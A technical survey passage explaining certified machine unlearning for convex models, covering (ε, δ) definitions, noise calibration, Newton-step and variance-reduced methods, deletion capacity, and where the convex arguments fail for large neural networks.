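# Theoretical guarantees for machine unlearning and what they say about deployed models

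## What unlearning is and what a guarantee promises

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training data's influence from a machine-learning model without retraining the model from scratch. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and for some years privacy was the main motive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that their personal data be erased. A company can delete a row from a database in seconds, but removing that row's influence from a model is much harder. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data, but thousands of classifiers had already been trained on the collection.

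Developers now have several reasons to want a deployed model to unlearn something. A person may ask them to erase private records, or a publisher may object to copyrighted text in the training set. Some of the data may turn out to be wrong, or an attacker may have planted it. The model may also have acquired dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. In that case, the target is a subject that many documents touch on rather than a list of records. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, classes the removal of private and copyrighted data as "access revocation" and the other cases as "model correction". He thinks someone may demand proof of revocation. He argues that a formal guarantee would be welcome for correction but is not strictly necessary, since people already deploy models that they merely consider safe enough.

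For some unlearning procedures researchers do have a proof. Most of these proofs assume a simpler kind of model than a large neural network.

### How a record gets into the parameters

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and training sets those numbers. For each training example a *loss* measures how far the model's output lies from the right answer. Training tries to make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

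$$\hat F(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w,z_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters and $z_i$ for the $i$-th example. For a neural network the search proceeds in small steps, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe in plain terms. The procedure starts from random parameter values, draws an example (in practice a small batch), computes the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it draws the next batch. Once training ends, the model no longer needs the examples. It runs on the parameters alone.

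Deleting a record from a dataset does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Suppose the model is a single number $w$ and the loss on a record $z$ is the squared distance $(w-z)^2$. The best $w$ is then the average of the data, so the records 2, 4, 6 and 8 give a model of 5. The model does not store the 8, but it would have been 4 without that record, and deleting the 8 from the file leaves it at 5. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, note that an average is easy to correct by subtracting the deleted records' share and rescaling. Here that gives $\frac{4}{3}\left(5-\frac{8}{4}\right)=4$, the same result as training on the other three records.

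Nobody has such a formula for a neural network. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a practical way to measure how one example affected the parameters, and partly to randomness in how training draws and orders its batches. Training is also cumulative, so an early step taken because of one record changes the starting point of every later step. Many different parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, so it is hard to tell from the final parameters which records led to them. Yet outsiders can often detect a record's influence. In a *membership inference attack*, someone who can only query the model works out whether a given record was in its training data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites such attacks as the reason why deleting the stored record is not enough.

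A trained model sometimes lacks the information needed for a correct deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies procedures that receive only the trained model and the examples to delete. It shows that, depending on the learning method, different data sets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose the model is the median of the data. The records 1, 5, 9 and the records 1, 5, 6 both have the median 5, but deleting the 1 changes the median to 7 in the first set and 5.5 in the second. Someone who has only the model (5) and the deleted record (1) cannot tell which answer is right.

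### Retraining as the standard, exact and approximate

The *forget set* is the set of training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The *retrained model* is the one that the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. It is the usual standard of comparison because the forget set did not influence it. Sekhari and colleagues note that training can take weeks and resources worth millions, which rules out retraining for every removal request.

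Retraining does not always produce the same model, though, because the final parameters depend on the random starting values and on how the batches are shuffled. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models trained on different data can have the same ones. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore shows very little about whether the unlearning worked. We have to compare two *distributions*, meaning how often unlearning produces each possible model and how often retraining does.

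Unlearning is *exact* when the two distributions are identical. Ginart and colleagues defined deletion this way and built two procedures for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around central points. Across six data sets, these procedures handled deletions over 100 times faster on average than recomputing the clusters. For neural networks, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains one model per shard, and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion request then affects only one shard's model, which can be retrained from a saved checkpoint instead of from scratch. Proving that SISA is exact takes no difficult theorem, because the other models never processed the deleted record.

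SISA reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. With 20 shards, it handled 8 requests on a data set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than retraining, and 18 requests on images of house numbers 2.45 times faster, while losing under 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained network recovered most of the lost accuracy. SISA's unlearning is also exact only in the sense that the unlearned ensemble matches a retrained ensemble. The guarantee does not cover the single large model that a developer might have preferred to train.

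*Approximate* unlearning allows some difference between the distributions in exchange for speed. Many approximate methods are heuristics. One of the simplest, *gradient ascent unlearning*, updates the model to raise its loss on the forget set, in the hope that the result resembles a retrained model. There is usually no proof that it does. *Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with a proven bound on the difference. The *certificate* is the proved statement, together with its assumptions and numbers.

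### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, trace the approximate notion to an appendix by Ginart and colleagues. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, then gave it the form that most later work uses, taking the mathematics from differential privacy, a theory of how little an output can reveal about any one person's data. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the full data set, $D_f$ for the forget set, $D_r$ for the retain set and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every data set, every permitted forget set and every set $S$ of possible models,

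$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r)\in S]+\delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in S]+\delta.$$

For any property a model might have, the probability that unlearning produces a model with that property is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus δ. The same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) interprets ε as a limit on how much information about an individual someone could extract from the model, and δ as allowing for some chance that this protection fails. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that the definition then reduces to exact unlearning.

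Suppose ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, and the property is that the model assigns a deleted patient's true diagnosis a probability above 99%. Suppose also that 2% of retraining runs would produce such a model anyway, because other patients' records suggest the same diagnosis. Since $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$, the probability that training followed by unlearning produces such a model is at most $1.65\times 0.02+0.00001$, or about 3.3%. By the second inequality, it is at least about 1.2%.

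The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε and δ. With ε = 5, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, and the two inequalities together allow the probability of the same event to rise from 0.02 to 0.993. This still formally counts as a certificate. Liu asks what values of ε and δ suffice and who decides, but the definition does not specify either.

The company in the example will deploy one model, a single draw from the distribution. The certificate describes the procedure that made the draw and does not measure how much of the patient's record this particular model contains. It guarantees only that the model is about as informative about the patient as retraining would have left it, so the model may still reveal something about the patient.

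It is also not enough for the unlearned parameters to be close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues give a linear model in which each record has its own weight, which is zero if the record was absent from training and non-zero if it was present. An unlearning method can shrink this weight from 3 to 0.001, which brings the parameters very close to those of the retrained model, but anyone who looks at them can still see that the record was there. The event "this weight is not zero" has probability 0 under retraining and 1 after unlearning, so the inequality fails for every δ below 1. Certified methods generally add random noise at some point because enough noise makes a small leftover difference hard to tell from chance.

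Published definitions also differ in what they compare the unlearned model with. Sekhari and colleagues compare it with a model retrained without the forget set and then run through the unlearning procedure with an empty request. Any noise can therefore be added at the unlearning step, and the original training need not be random. Sarmasarkar and colleagues allow a comparison with the output of a "reference algorithm" that works from the retain set but need not be the original training procedure. A certificate under that definition shows that the unlearned model is close to *some* model built without the forget set, which may not be the model the developer would have trained.

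### What happens to the model afterwards

The bound also applies to anything later computed from the model, a property called *post-processing*. Let $g$ be any operation on a model, such as asking it a thousand questions and recording the answers, and let $T$ be a set of possible results. The result is in $T$ exactly when the model is in the set of models that $g$ maps into $T$. The bound applies to this set because the definition covers every set $S$ of models. If $g$ is random, averaging over its randomness preserves the bound.

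So a certificate covers all inputs, not just those on a list of test questions. The same ε and δ still hold if the model is later trained on new data or compressed. The certificate also limits every attack that works from the unlearned model. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) derives a cap on the advantage of any adversary, regardless of computing power. In the example above, the same inequalities imply that someone given a model equally likely to come from unlearning or from retraining can guess its origin correctly at most about 62 times in 100 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 5, the limit is above 99.

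The bound covers a later operation only if that operation starts from the unlearned model and uses nothing else that depends on the forget set. If the developer kept the deleted records and trains on them again, the bound no longer applies. It also does not cover someone who saved the original model and compares it with the unlearned one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues list published attacks that recover deleted samples from the difference between the two. When anyone can download a model's weights, people may well still have copies of the original.

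Mercuri and colleagues state the bound for a model's prediction on each single input instead of for the model as a whole. A bound on the whole model implies theirs by post-processing. But a model that kept a deleted record in a parameter no prediction uses would satisfy their bound and still violate the one on the whole model. This difference may be tolerable for a service that only returns answers, but not for published weights.

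### Slopes, curves and bowls

The conditions in these theorems mostly concern the shape of the loss. If each position in a landscape is a setting of the parameters and the height there is the loss, training moves downhill.

The *gradient* points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and training steps the opposite way. The *Hessian* is the table of the loss's second derivatives. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, which can differ by direction; a narrow ravine has high curvature across it and little along it. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, and a small displacement $d$ from that point produces a gradient of roughly $Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Many unlearning methods rely on this approximation.

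A loss is *Lipschitz* if its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, so a small change in the model's parameters can change the loss only by a limited amount. It is *smooth* if the slope itself cannot change abruptly. It is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Any local minimum of a convex loss is therefore a global minimum, although many parameter settings may share it. A *strongly convex* loss curves upward everywhere at least as fast as some fixed parabola, so it has exactly one lowest point.

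Strong convexity is the most useful property for a proof. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, which determines where retraining would end up, and removing one record out of many moves it only slightly. Guo and colleagues obtain strong convexity by adding a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, to a convex loss. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so retraining may finish at a different one from the original run even if the deleted record hardly mattered.

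### Three uses of the word "stability"

Work on unlearning uses "stability" in three senses, and a result about one is not evidence about another. *Algorithmic stability*, as Ginart and colleagues use the term, means that the output of training changes little when a few training examples are removed. *Linear stability* means that repeated unlearning updates stay near the original trained parameters. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026), a stable model is therefore one on which unlearning fails. *Durability*, which some writers also call stability, means that the unlearned behaviour survives later changes to the model, such as further training or compression. Liu remarks that unlearning without a formal guarantee can itself be unlearned. The post-processing property does not ensure durability either. If later training on new data would bring the behaviour back in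 a retrained model, it may also bring it back in the unlearned one without violating the certificate.

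## How algorithmic stability produces a certificate

Most proofs in approximate unlearning use algorithmic stability. They bound the distance between the trained model and the retrained one, then show how much random noise is enough to hide a difference of that size. For a strongly convex loss, both steps take only a few lines of algebra.

### How far apart the two models can lie

Let $r$ be the forget set's share of the training data. Write $F_f$ for the average loss on the forget set and $F_r$ for the average loss on the retain set. The training loss is a weighted average of the two:

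$$\hat F(w)=(1-r)\,F_r(w)+r\,F_f(w).$$

Suppose training runs until it reaches the lowest point, $w^*$. The gradient of $\hat F$ is zero there, so its two parts cancel:

$$\nabla F_r(w^*)=-\frac{r}{1-r}\,\nabla F_f(w^*).$$

In the one-number model from the previous section, the records 2, 4, 6 and 8 gave $w^*=5$. At that point, the slope of the squared loss is −6 on the record 8 and averages 2 over the other three. The forget set, the record 8, is a quarter of the data, so $r/(1-r)$ is one third, and a third of 6 is 2, which matches the average slope over the other three.

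If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, the forget gradient has norm at most $L$, so the retain gradient at $w^*$ has norm at most $L\,r/(1-r)$. When the forget set is small, the retain gradient is therefore already close to zero at the trained model.

Strong convexity turns this small gradient into a small distance. If the loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$, its gradient grows by at least $\mu$ for every unit of distance from the minimum. Retraining ends at the minimum of $F_r$, which we can call $w_r^*$. A gradient of at most $L\,r/(1-r)$ therefore puts $w^*$ within

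$$\lVert w^*-w_r^*\rVert\;\le\;\frac{L}{\mu}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

of the retrained model. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, use the bound in this form. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, use one that is twice as large.

Take a forget set of one record in a thousand ($r=0.001$), with $L=1$ and $\mu=0.01$. The bound is $100\times 0.001001$, or about 0.1.

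A developer can tighten the bound by penalizing large weights more heavily, which raises $\mu$, though the model then fits its data less closely. $L$ is a worst case over all possible records and may be much too pessimistic for the ones being deleted. Van Waerebeke and colleagues prove that $L$ can be replaced with the length of the forget gradient at $w^*$, which a developer can measure. That length may be far below $L$ if the model already fits the forgotten records well.

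A loss cannot be both strongly convex and Lipschitz everywhere, because strong convexity makes the slope grow without limit away from the minimum and a Lipschitz loss has a bounded slope. The theorems therefore confine the model to a bounded region, which according to Van Waerebeke and colleagues can be at most $4L/\mu$ across, or 400 in the example.

### Hiding the difference with noise

A distance of 0.1 is not enough for a certificate, because even a tiny remaining difference can reveal a deleted record. The simplest remedy is to add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. The unlearned model is then a random point in a bell-shaped cloud around $w^*$, and a retrained model with noise from the same distribution is a random point in a cloud of the same shape around $w_r^*$. Someone who sees a single model has to guess which cloud it came from.

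The usual formula for the standard deviation of the noise, valid for ε below 1, comes from differential privacy:

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

where Δ is the largest possible distance between the two centres. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and Δ = 0.1, it gives a σ of about 0.97. Van Waerebeke and colleagues use 2.5 in place of 1.25, which raises σ to about 1.00.

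To see why this is enough, look at the line through the two centres. In every direction at right angles to it the clouds are the same, so only a model's position along the line carries information. Let $x$ be that position, measured from $w^*$ towards $w_r^*$. The density of the first cloud divided by that of the second is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2-2x\Delta}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$ only where $x$ is below $\Delta/2-\varepsilon\sigma^2/\Delta$, which is about −4.65 in the example. A draw from the first cloud would have to land at least 4.8 standard deviations from its centre, on the side away from $w_r^*$. The probability of that is less than one in a million, well below the δ of one in a hundred thousand. By symmetry, the same holds in the other direction.

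Finding the exact direction of this line requires finding $w_r^*$, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. The noise therefore goes into every parameter, and its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, $d$. For 100 parameters, the length is about 9.7, nearly a hundred times the distance it has to hide. Under strong convexity, noise of that size raises the average loss by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\sigma^2 d$, or about 0.47. For a billion parameters, the length is about 30,700. The region in which the assumptions can hold is at most 400 across, so noise on this scale would destroy the model.

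This argument compares the unlearned model with a *noised* retrained model. A developer who retrained would normally release $w_r^*$ itself, and no certificate of this kind can hold for that comparison, because retraining produces exactly $w_r^*$ with probability 1, while a procedure that ends by adding Gaussian noise produces it with probability 0. Van Waerebeke and colleagues' definition, like that of Sarmasarkar and colleagues, allows the comparison to be with any algorithm that uses only the retain set. The certificate therefore limits what the model reveals about the forget set but does not show that the model is accurate.

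Many papers measure accuracy only after a real deletion request and ignore the accuracy of the comparison model. Regehr and colleagues built a procedure that exploits this gap. It checks whether it has received a deletion request and, if it has not, returns a model drawn from a widely spread distribution, which makes the comparison distribution easy to match. They proved that the procedure has the best possible error under the usual rule, then argued that it goes against the spirit of unlearning. Their own definition also requires the comparison model to be accurate.

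### Optimising before adding noise

The noise is proportional to the distance, so shortening the distance first reduces the noise needed. The unlearning procedure starts at $w^*$ and takes gradient steps on the retain set alone. Suppose the loss is also smooth with constant $\beta=1$, meaning that its gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Each step of size $1/\beta$ then multiplies the distance to $w_r^*$ by at most $1-\mu/\beta$, or 0.99.

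After 460 such steps, the distance has fallen from 0.1 to below 0.001. The noise also falls, to 0.0097 per parameter, or a total length of 0.097 for 100 parameters. A billion parameters would still need noise of length 307. Reducing that to 0.1 takes about 1,260 steps in all. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the reduction.

Retraining benefits from the same logarithm, however. If it starts at a distance of 10 from $w_r^*$, it needs 460 steps to come within 0.1, and the remaining work is the same as for unlearning. Unlearning therefore saves only those 460 steps, each of which is a pass through the whole retain set. If the target is very precise, they are a small part of the total. Regehr and colleagues accordingly credit the method with a logarithmic speedup over retraining.

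The noise can also be added first, but it must then have its full size, 0.97 per parameter in the example. Training on the retain set then repairs much of the damage. Those steps use nothing from the forget set, so they count as post-processing and the values of ε and δ still hold. A third group of methods adds a little noise at every step. Van Waerebeke and colleagues describe all three as standard ways to build a certified *first-order* method, one that uses gradients but no second derivatives.

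### One Newton step

Guo and colleagues took a different route for linear classifiers, replacing many small steps with a single large one. Newton's method uses the Hessian to estimate where the minimum lies and jumps there directly:

$$w'=w^*-H_r^{-1}\,\nabla F_r(w^*)=w^*+\frac{r}{1-r}\,H_r^{-1}\,\nabla F_f(w^*),$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss at $w^*$. The second form follows from the cancellation at the start of this section. It shows that the step raises the forget loss, as gradient ascent unlearning does, but with a size and direction that the curvature of the retain loss determines.

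In the one-number model, the retain gradient at 5 is 2 and the curvature is also 2, so the step leads to $5-2/2=4$, exactly the retrained model. One step is enough because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of logistic regression varies, so the step misses the retrained model by a small amount, and noise must be added to hide the difference.

Sekhari and colleagues bound this leftover by assuming that the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. As Regehr and colleagues restate the result, the leftover is at most of the order of

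$$\frac{ML^2}{\mu^3}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of forgotten records and $n$ the number of training records. Because the fraction is squared, deleting a tenth as many records makes the leftover a hundred times smaller. The constants in front can be very large, though. With $L=1$, $\mu=0.01$ and $M=1$, deleting one record in a thousand gives a leftover bound of about 1. That is ten times the distance before the step, so the theorem offers no reason to take it. Ignoring constant factors, the bound becomes useful once the forget set is smaller than one record in ten thousand. At one in a hundred thousand, it is 0.0001, against 0.001 without the step.

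The Hessian also takes a lot of memory and computation. It has $d^2$ entries, or $10^{18}$ for a billion parameters. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) put the running time at the order of $nd^2+d^{2.38}$ in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*. Versions for neural networks have to damp or approximate the Hessian, and they need different proofs.

### Retraining only with a small probability

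All the methods so far change the model at every request. Ullah and colleagues developed an alternative in 2021, and Regehr and colleagues cite their work for linking unlearning to *total-variation stability*. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A training procedure is stable in this sense if removing the forget set from the training data changes its distribution over models by at most a small distance ρ.

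When two distributions are this close, a single random draw can usually serve as a sample from both. Let $p(w)$ be the probability density of the model $w$ under training on all the data, and $q(w)$ its density under training on the retain set. The procedure keeps the existing model with probability $\min(1,\,q(w)/p(w))$. If it rejects the model, it draws a new one with density proportional to $\max(0,\,q(w)-p(w))$. The resulting model follows $q$ exactly, so the unlearning is exact and needs no ε or δ. This construction is a *coupling*. The chance of rejection equals the total variation distance, so it is at most ρ.

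The total variation distance between the two Gaussian clouds above, with centres 0.1 apart and σ = 0.97, is about 0.04. If the original training had included that noise, the developer could keep the model unchanged for about 96 requests in 100 and would have to produce a new one for the other 4.

Computing $q(w)$ for these clouds requires $w_r^*$, which the developer can only find by retraining. Ullah and colleagues' procedures add noise at every step of stochastic gradient descent, so the developer can test the training run one step at a time. If a batch contained a deleted record, the developer recomputes that batch's gradient without the record and compares the two densities at the point the run reached. Training resumes only from the first step that fails the test. The developer has to store the intermediate models and batches for this, and the original model contains noise even if nobody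 asks for a deletion.

### How many records can go

Differential privacy can provide a guarantee without an unlearning step. A training procedure is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes its distribution over models, in the same ε and δ sense as before. The trained model is then already close in distribution to one trained without that record, so the developer can ignore the request. Regehr and colleagues note that training must meet a limit of ε/m for each record to cover $m$ records at once. The guarantee must also hold for every forget set that anyone might later request, whereas an unlearning procedure handles only the one it receives.

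To measure how much that knowledge is worth, Sekhari and colleagues introduced *deletion capacity*. Let $F_P$ be the average loss on fresh data and $F_P^*$ its lowest possible value. The deletion capacity at an allowed error α is

$$\max\Big\{m:\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|D_f|\le m}F_P\big(U(A(D),D,D_f)\big)\Big]-F_P^*\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum represents an adversary who chooses which records to delete after seeing the data. For procedures that already satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning, the definition gives the number of records that can be deleted before the model becomes too inaccurate.

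Sekhari and colleagues found that differentially private training in general guarantees the deletion of only about $n/\sqrt d$ records. Their Newton-step procedure guarantees about $n/d^{1/4}$, so an unlearning step does achieve something that privacy during training does not. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, then settled the privacy side. For strongly convex losses, they proved a capacity of the order of

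$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

and showed that no procedure can do better in the worst case if it stores nothing about the training data besides the model.

Huang and Canonne still see a case for such procedures. Better unlearning methods keep the training data, or a summary of it, so they create a new privacy risk because an intruder could steal what they keep. However, Radić and colleagues prove that a procedure given only the model and the forget set can handle arbitrary requests only if the learning algorithm has memorised a certain amount about its training data. Ordinary training may discard some of that information.

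Allouah and colleagues removed the dependence on dimension. They analysed the method described above, which optimises on the retain set and then adds noise, but fixed the noise level first. For a target error α on the retain set, each parameter receives noise with variance $\alpha/(2\beta d)$. The expected squared length of the whole noise vector is then $\alpha/(2\beta)$ for any number of parameters, and the noise raises the loss by at most α/4. Training and unlearning must both come close enough to their minima for this noise to hide the difference between the resulting models. The required distance shrinks as $d$ grows, but each gradient step shortens the distance by a constant factor, so the extra work grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

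The resulting capacity is on the order of $n\sqrt{\alpha}$. Allouah and colleagues cite lower bounds from robust statistics to argue that no method can improve on it in general. Retraining has the same limit. If an adversary deletes the $m$ largest of the $n$ records in an average, even perfect retraining returns a value shifted by an amount on the order of $m/n$. The squared error is then on the order of $(m/n)^2$, which stays below $\alpha$ only while $m$ is below about $n\sqrt{\alpha}$.

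The table takes the formulas that Allouah and colleagues compare and evaluates them for a million training records, an allowed error of 0.01 and ε = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | 10,000 parameters | 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, no unlearning step (Huang and Canonne) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Newton step (Sekhari and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Gradient descent on the retain set, then noise (Allouah and colleagues) | 100,000 | 100,000 |

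A sharper analysis by Regehr and colleagues raises the Newton figures to roughly 32,000 and 3,200 under the same simplifications.

The constants make a great difference to these numbers. Allouah and colleagues' bound on the error for fresh data contains the term

$$\frac{6\beta L^2}{\mu^2}\left(\frac1n+\Big(\frac mn\Big)^2\right).$$

With the values from the worked example, the factor in front is 60,000. For a million records, the $1/n$ part alone comes to 0.06, so the bound exceeds the allowed 0.01 even with no deletions. For 100 million records, the bound permits about 40,000 deletions, or 0.04% of the data, whereas $n\sqrt\alpha$ gives 10%. The expression $n\sqrt\alpha$ correctly describes how capacity grows, but a developer who used it as a quota would allow far more deletions than the bound permits.

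The published proof also contained a mistake. Regehr and colleagues traced it to a step that treated the gradient of $F_P$ as zero at the minimum of the retain loss. $F_P$ and the retain loss generally have different minima, so that gradient need not be zero. Regehr and colleagues gave a corrected argument that establishes the same accuracy as retraining. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their paper and report that only numerical constants changed.

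The certificate in their theorem holds without convexity, as long as the loss has a unique global minimum that the optimiser can find, as in principal component analysis and some matrix completion problems. The capacity result assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the forgotten records come from the same distribution as the rest. Without the assumption about the distribution and a Lipschitz limit, a single outlying record can move the minimum arbitrarily far.

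Regehr and colleagues then asked how accurate *any* unlearning procedure could be, with unlimited computing time and all the data in storage. They found that the best possible error, up to a factor of the condition number $\beta/\mu$, is of the order of

$$\frac1n+\Big(\frac mn\Big)^2e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which exists even without deletions. The second is the error added by unlearning, and it exceeds the first when $m$ is greater than about $\sqrt n$, or 1,000 records out of a million. Retraining from scratch has the same two terms without the exponential factor. With ε = 0.5 and 100 parameters, that factor is 0.99, so the best possible procedure has practically the same rate as retraining.

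The exponential factor matters only when ε is at least about as large as $d$. At ε = 100 and 100 parameters, it reduces the second term to about 14% of its value, but $e^{\varepsilon}$ is then more than $10^{43}$. Such a certificate guarantees little, as the procedure that achieves the optimal rate shows. When ε is large, this procedure usually returns a point close to $w^*$, the model trained on the forgotten data. It still satisfies the definition because the comparison run occasionally returns a point from a wide ball that contains every possible $w^*$. Raising δ above zero does not improve the optimal rate, although it helps considerably for many tasks in differential privacy.

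### When unlearning costs more than retraining

For strongly convex losses and any useful ε, then, a certified method cannot be much more accurate than retraining. It can save time, but whether it does depends on how precise the result has to be.

The earlier step counts were for full gradients, each of which requires a pass through the entire retain set. Large-scale training uses stochastic gradients, computed from single records or small batches. Van Waerebeke and colleagues therefore count the stochastic steps a method needs to bring its expected loss on the retain set within $e$ of the minimum. Retraining needs on the order of $1/e$ steps. The best earlier certified first-order method, *noise and fine-tune*, needs about $r^2/e^2$. A small forget set lowers this count through $r^2$, because it leaves $w^*$ near the answer, but the count grows faster than retraining's as $e$ shrinks.

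Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data and $e$ is expressed as a fraction of a fixed reference error. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 100 steps of noise and fine-tune, compared with 1,000 steps of retraining. Reaching 0.00001 takes about a million steps of noise and fine-tune but only 100,000 of retraining. The two methods take about the same number of steps when the target error is $r^2$, which is 0.0001 here.

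This weakness extends beyond one algorithm. In *When to Forget?* (2025), Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi, Neglia and Scaman had already shown that no certified first-order method that ignores the forget set during its updates can beat retraining in a certain range of low errors. The one-number model helps explain why. The retrained answer is 4, where the average retain gradient is zero. But a stochastic step uses only one record, and the slope at 4 is 4 for the record 2, 0 for the record 4 and −4 for the record 6. Even a procedure that starts at 4 will keep jumping away from it, and averaging out these jumps takes many steps however close the start was.

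The 2026 paper uses the forget set to reduce the jumps. Its method, Variance-Reduced Unlearning (VRU), draws a retained record $z_r$ and a forgotten record $z_f$ at each step and replaces the usual gradient with

$$g=\nabla f(w,z_r)-\nabla f(w^*,z_r)-\frac{r}{1-r}\,\nabla f(w^*,z_f).$$

The last two terms average to zero, by the same cancellation at $w^*$ that gave the distance bound, so $g$ points in the right direction on average. The first two terms nearly cancel when $w$ is close to $w^*$, because both use the same retained record. The third term is small when the forget set is small. At $w=4$ in the example, drawing the record 2 gives $g=4-6+2=0$, and the records 4 and 6 also give zero, so the procedure stays at the right answer.

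Since the procedure subtracts $g$, the third term moves the model towards a higher loss on the forget set. This makes VRU a form of gradient ascent unlearning with a certificate. Ordinary versions need a tuned weight to balance ascent on the forget set against descent on the retain set, and the retrained model is generally not a fixed point of their updates. In VRU, the size of the forget set determines the weight, and the forget gradient is always computed at $w^*$ instead of at the current model. VRU also keeps the model within a distance $(L/\mu)\,r/(1-r)$ of $w^*$, a ball that must contain the retrained model. It adds Gaussian noise only at the end, and needs less noise the longer it has run.

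VRU needs on the order of $r^2/e$ steps, so it benefits from a small forget set and keeps retraining's milder dependence on the error. Van Waerebeke and colleagues also prove that when the forget set is small enough and the error is below a threshold roughly proportional to $r^2$, VRU is faster on the hardest losses than any certified first-order method that ignores the forget set.

This short formula omits factors that affect how small the forget set must be. The bound on VRU's computation relative to retraining includes the cube of the condition number and a term that grows with $d$. With a condition number of 100, 100 parameters and the same ε and δ as before, it guarantees less computation than retraining only if the forget set is smaller than about three records in a million. This is a worst-case bound, and Van Waerebeke and colleagues point out that only the curvature near $w^*$ matters.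 Still, the theorem alone does not guarantee a reduction for the forget set of one record in a thousand.

In their experiments, the method did much better than that. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and removed between 0.1% and 10% of the data, giving each method a computing budget equal to ten passes of retraining. Over 30 runs, VRU had the lowest error of all the certified and retraining methods at every size of forget set. At 0.1%, its advantage was close to a factor of 100. However, the privacy setting was lenient, corresponding to an ε of about 5 at δ = 0.00001, which is a very weak guarantee. The researchers measured the sensitivity that sets the noise level because they couldn't feasibly compute a bound on it in most of their settings. A developer who wants to avoid retraining may have no way to make that measurement.

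A second experiment compared VRU with uncertified methods, including two that use gradient ascent. Membership inference attacks were least accurate against VRU, but they were also right only slightly more than half the time against most of the other methods. Van Waerebeke and colleagues explain that such attacks work best on large models that memorise their data, and that they can detect little in a strongly convex model. When the forget set was 10% of the data, VRU had a higher error than the uncertified methods because it was the only one that added noise. The researchers suggest that practitioners may prefer to retrain for deletions of that size.

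## What becomes of the certificate in large neural networks

The proofs for convex losses assume that the training loss curves upward everywhere and that training reaches its single lowest point. They also assume that the developer knows the constants in the bound and still has the retain set, and that the model has a moderate number of parameters. Large neural networks violate most of these assumptions. Some violations make the bound on the distance between the trained and retrained models false, while others leave it true but so loose that the noise needed for a certificate would make the model useless.

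### Where the convex argument breaks

Without strong convexity, a small gradient no longer implies that the retrained model is close. For example, the one-parameter training loss $(w^2-1)^2+0.01w$ has two valleys, near −1 and 1, and the slight tilt makes the left one deeper. If deleting a record reverses the tilt to $-0.01w$, the new loss has a gradient of length 0.02 and a curvature of about 8 at the old minimum, so the convex formula would put the retrained model within 0.0025 of that minimum. But the lowest point is now in the other valley, almost 2 away, so noise calibrated to 0.0025 would not hide the difference.

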